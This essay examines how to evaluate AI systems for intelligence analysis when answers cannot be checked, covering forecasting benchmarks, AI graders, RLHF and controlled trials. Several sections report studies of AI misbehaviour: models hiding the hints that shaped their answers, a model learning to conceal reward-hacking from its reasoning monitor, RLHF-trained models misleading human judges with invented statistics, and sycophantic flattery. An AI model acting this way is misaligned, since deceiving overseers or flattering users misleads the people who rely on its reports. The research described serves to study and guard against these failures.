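AI now has a very good record on forecasts that can be checked. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A year earlier, Robert de Neufville thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks it is close, but calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head comparisons.

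Winning a contest also depends partly on luck and tactics. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote a winner who structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. For example, someone forecasting American politics in 2023 could have assumed that one party was certain to win the next presidential election, and had a roughly even chance of looking brilliant on every question that depended on the result.

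Metaculus, which hosts the cup, also runs a more controlled comparison called *FutureEval*, in which developers enter their bots in a seasonal tournament and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

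ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, describes how it works. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from databases of things like stock prices and armed conflict, and the rest come from public forecasting platforms, including prediction markets. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

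Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives overall forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

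In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued, with caveats, that the two were tied. The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical adjustment for the different sets of questions. By August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the criticism is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

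### Leaked answers

A system can also score well because it already has the answer. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often *backtest* instead. They ask a system about events that happened after a past date and try to keep it from using anything written after that date.

Paleka and colleagues show how hard it is to test forecasting systems fairly on past questions. A researcher in 2025 might use an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A system that knew the date of the test could infer that the answer was no, because the question could have been settled by 2025 only if she had died. Date limits on web searches are also unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous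 only during the pandemic.

Even a partial leak can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat leaked information as pulling an honest forecast some fraction w of the way toward the outcome, which gives

Brier score with leak = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

Suppose the neighbor attacks after a forecast of 40% made without leaked information, which scores 0.36. A system that picks up half the leaked signal would forecast 70% and score 0.09, reducing the error by three-quarters. In this model, the distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people and then got heavy coverage. Many of the events that critics blame intelligence agencies for missing fit this description.

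The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after that point, so none could have memorized the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, which the check would count as a leak, because their training data was more informative about the period just after it ended than about later months. Using better methods, such as comparing a model with a second one whose data ended earlier, Zhang and Stadie found one apparent leak among leading models and no significant leak in five others with suspicious gaps. Backtests can therefore be useful, but only with an outside reference such as the second model.

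The research organization Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench avoids the problem by using questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This works well for forecasts that look a few months ahead. Researchers would have to wait ten years to test forecasts of a ten-year trend this way, and by then hardly anyone would be using the system they had tested. Evidence about long-term forecasts must therefore come largely from backtests, where leaks are hardest to rule out.

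### Copied prices

Tests on future events have a different weakness. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and some systems more or less repeat it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's team, which found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would have received in August 2026 by submitting those prices unchanged.

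| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than a coin toss without the price, and with it they still did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have.

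Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. That price is a demanding standard because it reflected ten more days of news than the price in the prompts. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, and the superforecasters saw prices too.

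Good Judgment describes a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and it wrote in one explanation that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Forecasting from market prices is sensible, but a prediction market needs an outcome before it can pay anyone, so nobody can run a normal market on a question that will never resolve. Prices therefore help a system that relies on them with the questions that make up its track record, but not with unresolvable questions, on which its users have little other guidance.

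### Intentions and long-term trends

Most of the tested questions also differ from the ones officials find hardest. As of April 2026, ForecastBench asked only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add questions about ranges of values. About half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of its question bank came from a single database of armed conflict. Paleka and colleagues found that these questions followed a few templates, such as whether the number of conflicts in a region would rise, which makes them less useful as practice for intelligence work than their subject suggests. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

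Suppose two AI systems give the same forecasts in the attack-warning case. One only counts troops, while the other also works out what the neighbor's leader wants. The government now asks whether the leader fears a blockade or wants territory, because a private assurance would help only in the first case. The system that understands the leader may have a useful answer, but the one that counts troops may produce an equally fluent guess, and the government couldn't tell from their scores which system it is using.

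A system might even learn habits that improve its forecasting record but mislead its users on other questions. Central banks usually signal their decisions in advance, so a system that takes official statements at face value should forecast interest rates well. The same habit would be disastrous when a leader issues statements to hide a planned surprise attack.

Long-term trends are difficult for another reason, which is that small errors add up. Suppose a foreign government has a 2% chance of falling each quarter. One system correctly says 2% every time and another says 1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, and it would take about 3,100 independent quarterly questions for that gap to reach two standard errors. But over ten years, or 40 quarters, the chance that the government falls is

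1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%

The other system's forecasts imply 33%. Two systems with nearly the same record would therefore disagree about whether the government is more likely than not to fall within a decade. Both figures also depend on the risk staying constant. Much of the job is foreseeing how the risk will change, and a record of 90-day forecasts is weak evidence of whether a system can do that.

Accuracy sometimes doesn't carry over even between questions that do resolve. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) asked two leading models to continue series of numbers using only the earlier values. Over short periods, both beat a simple method that repeats the last seasonal pattern. Over medium and long periods, GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were 7.1% and 4.9% larger than the simple method's. Results on number series are weak evidence about how a model would do on politics.

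Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are closer to intelligence work because they resemble the contingent predictions that Willmoore Kendall wanted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

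The accuracy of forecasts can depend on a question's subject as well as its form. Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in that time. One such miss proves little, and some experts don't accept that there is a pattern. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a similar problem in about a million crowd forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

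### Evidence that would support the carry-over

To settle this, researchers need questions that looked uncheckable when a system answered them but that someone later managed to answer. More questions of the usual kind would only make the score on that kind of question more precise.

An agency could ask 20 AI systems today about the intentions of foreign leaders, seal the answers, and score them when an archive opens, an official defects, or a government falls and its records come out. If the systems with the best ordinary forecasting records also judged those leaders' intentions best, that would be good evidence that forecasting skill carries over to judging intentions. If the two rankings were unrelated, a good forecasting record would be no reason to trust a system about intentions.

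To avoid waiting decades, researchers could work with an archive that holds relevant documents it hasn't yet published. They would write the questions from these documents, which the AI systems couldn't have trained on. Memoirs or news reports might still have revealed some of the answers, so the researchers should list every kind of leak they haven't ruled out, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) advises. The secrets that eventually come out may also be easier to judge than those that never do; for example, a file can show that a leader ordered an invasion without showing why.

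The closest existing study tested human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored them on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's view of the more distant risks. It will take much longer to learn whether the individuals who scored best were also right about those risks.

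Researchers can get faster answers by removing a system's advantages one at a time. They could withhold market prices, extend the forecasts from three months to two years, or choose countries that get little press coverage, and see how quickly the scores fall. A system that still scored well under all these conditions would be safer to rely on for unchecked questions than one whose scores collapsed without market prices.

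Games let researchers check forecasts on questions that the real world never answers. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. Researchers can replay a game many times to see the range of outcomes, or reload a saved position and change one thing to see its effect. They could also record the other players' plans and test whether an AI forecaster can work out what those players intend. Success in a game would be only modest evidence that a system could predict what real leaders will do, but one that couldn't tell a bluff from an invasion in Freeciv would be a poor choice for the government in the attack-warning case.

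## Judging AI by its stated reasoning

When nobody can check an AI system's answer, users can still examine the reasons it gives. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can ask for a full report with sources and assumptions. Someone can grade that text without knowing the right answer, much as agencies grade tradecraft.

Suppose an AI system produced the 40% estimate in the attack-warning case. A grader would check that the satellite photographs the system cites exist and show what it claims, and that each step in its reasoning follows from the ones before. The grader would also check whether the system presents an assumption as fact, for example that the neighbor calls up reserves only for a war, and whether it explains why the evidence supports 40% rather than 15%.

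### Rewarding steps or answers

AI developers also have to choose between rewarding method and rewarding results when they train a system. They can reward it for correct final answers, which they call outcome supervision, or for correct steps, which they call process supervision. Mathematics is convenient for comparing the two because the answers are known.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two models on grade-school problems. One was trained almost entirely on whether its final answers were right, and the other was trained to imitate people's worked solutions. They gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But when the final answer was right, the answer-trained model's reasoning contained a mistake in 19.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. In one solution,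 the answer-trained model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still correctly calculated how many face masks a man used in two days. The human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the gap in reasoning errors is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues then trained separate models as graders to help choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem. One grader was trained on whether final answers were right and the other on people's marks for individual steps. When the attempts came from the model that had imitated people, the two graders did about equally well. Surprisingly, the grader trained on answers agreed with people's marks on the steps more often (85%) than with whether the final answer was right (77%). They suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad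 reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test at OpenAI on harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A grader trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

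The table shows how often each method picked a solution with the right final answer. The graders chose from 1,860 attempts per problem on the main test and 100 per problem on recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in training.

| How the solution was chosen | Main test | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Grader trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Grader trained on answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
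| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison is imperfect. In a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, the grader trained on steps still did better, though a large model supplied the labels instead of people. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier experiment found little difference in final answers because it used far fewer step labels.

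These results seem to support judging by process more than the forecasting experiment did, where people held accountable for outcomes were more accurate. But nobody can prove that a forecaster weighed a news story correctly in the way they can prove that a step in a mathematical solution is valid. Both mathematical experiments also relied on known answers to show that the graders were useful.

Later work found that the method doesn't extend easily. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step graders typically failed on harder mathematics than they had trained on, and did worse than general language models asked to criticize each step. Outside mathematics, it can be unclear whether a step was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI systems take actions, developers have to estimate the quality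 of each action from the eventual outcome. They can't do this for reasoning about a leader's motives if the question is never resolved.

Some newer graders are closer to what an intelligence agency needs. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes one that checks both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved documents support it. But a grader may penalize expertise. The labeling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, count a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort or an obscure reference. Under that rule, an analyst's knowledge of how often the neighbor calls up its reserves might lower the grade.

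### AI graders at intelligence agencies

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help both to draft key judgments and to check drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said they wouldn't do the analysts' thinking, though drafting a key judgment comes close to doing that. The agency had also used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person helped write it, and that Ellis expected AI coworkers on all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

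If a model grades a report it drafted, it may miss its mistakes for the same reason it made them. An agency could use a different model to grade the report, but two models trained on similar text may miss some of the same mistakes. The agency could test the grader by planting known faults in a sample of reports and counting how many it catches.

IARPA, which ran the forecasting tournament, has taken a more cautious approach. In 2023 it invited proposals for REASON, a program to build software that comments on an analyst's draft. IARPA's description, *REASON*, compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The software would point out weaknesses in the argument and relevant evidence the analyst had missed, including contrary evidence. The program defines weak reasoning as reasoning that contains logical flaws or fails to substantiate the judgment, according to HSToday,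 a homeland security news site. An independent team was to test whether the software improved reports, but IARPA's description gives no results.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* presents REASON as a way to avoid errors like the reliance on the informant Curveball before the Iraq war. Such software could have warned analysts that they were relying on one man. To show them the evidence that he was lying, it would have needed access to the files where other officials had recorded their doubts.

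At least one Air Force intelligence office is still looking for a way to check whether AI meets ICD 203. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, it asks researchers how to verify that AI summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. The office notes that a model can invent sources and that the same input can produce different outputs.

In spring 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered that the report was false shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). CNN first reported the story, citing four sources, according to Slashdot's *Fake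 AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). A grader who insisted on tracing the claim about the cargo back to the original intelligence would have had a good chance of stopping the false report much earlier, without needing a forecasting record.

CIA director John Ratcliffe has nonetheless argued for speed, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

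### How well AI graders agree with people

Most public evidence on AI graders comes from education and cybersecurity. In *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), four small models graded student reports about a security incident. Each model was right at least 85% of the time on the criterion "phishing site disabled", but none was right more than 72% of the time on "incident reports". An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference, and an agency would want to know which of the nine standards its grader handles badly.

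Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) compared ten larger models with human experts on two kinds of writing task. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is

agreement = 1 − (observed squared gaps between scores / squared gaps expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On ODNI's scale from 0 to 3, scoring a report 1 when the expert gave it 2 counts as a disagreement of 1, while scoring it 0 when the expert gave it 3 counts as 9. Jiao and colleagues also examined whether each model scored consistently and whether it showed rater effects, such as scoring too harshly.

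Intelligence reports are also hard to judge because there is seldom a second answer to compare them with. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* therefore studies AI graders that score a single open-ended response without a reference answer. This is closer to an agency's situation than the common test in which a model picks the better of two responses.

Cybersecurity reports resemble intelligence analysis more closely than student essays do. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) tested AI graders on reports by security analysts, using criteria that included whether conclusions were linked to evidence. Some of the reports came from teams monitoring factories, buildings and computer networks. Because no public collection existed, the researchers also had a model write artificial reports, used a model to discard those of low quality, and chose ten after a manual review. Results on those ten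 may make AI graders look better than they are, because a model had already helped select the reports for quality.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests separately whether an AI system correctly extracts technical facts, such as the traces an attacker left, and how well its summary meets human experts' criteria. An agency could sensibly divide its own reviews in a similar way, using software to check quotations and dates, and experts to assess assumptions and probabilities.

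An AI grader could agree closely with experts and still give invalid grades. If it were trained to match people who reward headings over substance, it could learn the same bias and apply it to every report.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The main objection to grading an AI system's reasoning is that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that most of a model's reasoning happens in its network's activity, and that the written steps don't necessarily represent this activity. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

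In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the exact percentages may not apply to them.

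These figures may also exaggerate the problem for difficult work. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR used more complicated hints that models had to work through in writing. The models' reasoning almost always revealed that they had used these hints. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a long calculation than to a small bias, such as a tendency to agree with the person asking.

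An unfaithful explanation doesn't always matter. If an AI system writes a valid proof, the theorem is true whatever happened inside the network. The evidence in an intelligence report, however, doesn't strictly imply its conclusion. Two competent analysts could read the same photographs and judge the same event 15% and 40% likely, so a customer who accepts an AI system's 40% is partly trusting its unstated judgment.

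Suppose the defense minister mentions in his question that he already wants to reinforce the border. The system answers 40% and cites three brigades and a call-up of reserves. The agency should then ask the question many times with the remark and many times without it, since answers can vary by chance. If the answers stay near 40% with the remark and near 10% without it, but cite the same brigades and reserves, the remark influenced the forecast and the stated reasons omitted it. A tradecraft grader who read only the first report could give it full marks.

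Training on these grades could make the concealment worse. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and its written reasoning often revealed the cheating. When the researchers also penalized reasoning that revealed it, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar weakness in step graders, which models can learn to exploit without reasoning any better. An agency that wants to use stated reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid models trained to make their reasoning look good.

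### What the comparison with human analysts excuses

People don't always know their own reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned position, and virtually all denied that it could have mattered.

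Analysts also reach some conclusions by instinct and write the argument afterward. Kent's writer dropped a fact because he disliked where it was leading, so his explanation was unfaithful. ICD 203 graders can't observe an analyst's thinking, but they can still find a missing source or a bad inference. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject method grading for AI merely because an AI might write its reasons after reaching its conclusion.

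But an agency knows other things about its analysts. It may have watched an analyst work for years, and colleagues can question her about a judgment before it reaches a customer. Different analysts also have different biases, some of which cancel out. If one AI system writes a thousand reports, the same hidden bias could affect all of them, and its explanations could look equally convincing each time.

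An agency can ask an AI the same question again with one detail changed, which is an advantage over testing a human analyst, who would remember the first version. Agencies that trust AI as much as a person without running such tests would give up the best way to find out whether it deserves that trust.

### Catching bad work and certifying good work

A grader can reject an argument for one serious flaw, but to certify it must be satisfied with everything the conclusion depends on. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) includes this distinction in its instructions to an AI checker. A step the checker can't confirm stays "open", and the checker may call it "flawed" only if it can identify an explicit flaw. In an intelligence report, an invented source would be a flaw, while many judgments about a leader's intentions would stay open.

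Intelligence reports also differ from proofs in how errors spread. *Hard2Verify* (2025), another mathematical test, counts any step based on an earlier error as incorrect. That is right for a proof, but an attack warning may rest on photographs and an informant. If the informant lied, the photographs are still evidence, and the grader has to judge how much of the 40% they support alone.

Uesato and colleagues' results show how useful it can be to catch wrong answers. One of their systems got 14.1% of its answers wrong. When it withheld the 30% that its grader scored lowest, only 2.7% of the rest were wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it withheld about 12 of the 14 wrong ones and 18 right ones. An agency could send its lowest-scoring reports to a human reviewer instead of discarding them.

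Certifying is harder because it depends on the flaws the grader misses. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, 200 of them with seriously flawed reasoning, and the grader wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The table compares a grader that catches most of the flaws with the same grader after the system has learned to hide them.

| Share of flawed reports caught | Reports passed | Flawed reports among them |
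|---|---|---|
| 70% | 780 | 60 (7.7%) |
| 20% | 880 | 160 (18.2%) |

In the first row, grading cut the share of flawed reports from 20% to 7.7%. In the second, a passing grade is almost no evidence that a report is sound, although the grader still finds 40 bad reports. The agency would see fewer rejections and might conclude that the system had improved. It could test that conclusion by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the reports that passed.

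Even a grader that caught every flaw in the reasoning couldn't confirm that 40% was the right probability, because the system could argue carefully from real sources and still give the evidence too much weight.

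## Judging AI by user approval or by better decisions

Even when nobody can confirm that 40% is the right probability, the defense minister can say whether he found the answer helpful. User approval matters more for AI than customer satisfaction does for intelligence agencies, because developers use it to train the systems as well as assess them.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the standard formula is

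chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 60% of officials prefer an answer that says the minister's plan to wait is reasonable over one that warns him against waiting. The reward model can match their choices by scoring the reassuring answer about 0.41 higher. The developers then have the original model write many answers and adjust it so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. With enough training on this comparison, the model would reassure the minister nearly every time, even though 40% of officials preferred the warning. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, which weakens the effect.

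AI developers reward more than approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that flattered users, also mentions correctness and safety. But developers can reward correct answers only if they can recognize them. On a question such as what a neighboring country's leader wants, they have little to go on except whether people, or models imitating people, approve of the answer.

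### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

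| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, from two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it often failed the first test a student tried.

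As a result, approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose half of a system's answers are wrong and readers accept 80% of the correct ones. If they also accept 41% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If they accept 65% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 55%, only slightly above the 50% for all answers.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The models were small by today's standards, and readers with more time might have caught more errors. But a busy minister may not have more time, and for many of his questions nobody knows the correct answers needed to set the reward.

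### Flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated tests had generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company followed the users' judgment and released it. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking more users the same question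 probably wouldn't have helped, because the flattery may have been part of what they liked.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments, participants trusted the flattering models more and rated their replies as better. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put the difference in rated quality at 9%.

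People's preference for agreement seems fairly weak in the data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

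These averages combine very different results. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in a collection of votes by ordinary chatbot users. It was slightly negative in another collection, which drew on raters from five countries and was meant to capture diverse values. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who had asked about people's own conflicts, where flattery is probably most welcome. Together, the findings also suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy by choosing their raters and questions carefully.

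Sycophancy also depends on what a system knows about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

Telling a model not to flatter users does not reliably work. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much six models' agreement shifted when a question's wording favored one side or the other. Instructing the models to avoid sycophancy helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite nearly eliminated the shift, and they still responded to real evidence.

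### Persuaded judges

Even a system that never flatters anyone can win approval by arguing better than its readers can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity.

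Much of the advantage seems to have come from how much information AI provided. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

People who change their minds after hearing more information aren't necessarily making a mistake. But the AI argued for positions that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, so its success wasn't evidence that those positions were right. An agency could check its own system by having it write the best case that an attack is imminent and the best case that it isn't, then giving each official one of the two at random. If both groups were equally convinced, their approval would be little evidence of whether an attack was coming. Shorter reports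 might make officials harder to sway, but would also leave out evidence they need.

### Comparing results with and without AI

To measure an AI system's decision value, researchers need to know how people would have done without it. They can find out with randomized trials, in which chance determines who can use the AI or for which tasks.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial of this kind by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers measured

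change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They had recorded their time on each task, so they could have made a rough comparison. They seem to have misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. An official who says a report improved his decision is likewise guessing what he would have decided without it.

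The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no speedup. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them unaided. An agency that waits until its analysts depend on AI may have the same trouble finding a fair comparison.

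Surveys avoid that problem, but they again rely on people's guesses about how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April, the median technical worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to do. Similarly, if an agency wrote three times as many reports, most of the extra ones might not matter to anyone. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

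Speeding up one step may also do little for the final product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but part of the gain did not reach the finished software. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. If AI drafts pile up awaiting review at an intelligence agency, the customer may not receive better analysis any sooner.

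METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This shows that Fable 5 was more useful for that task, but not how much either model improved on working without AI.

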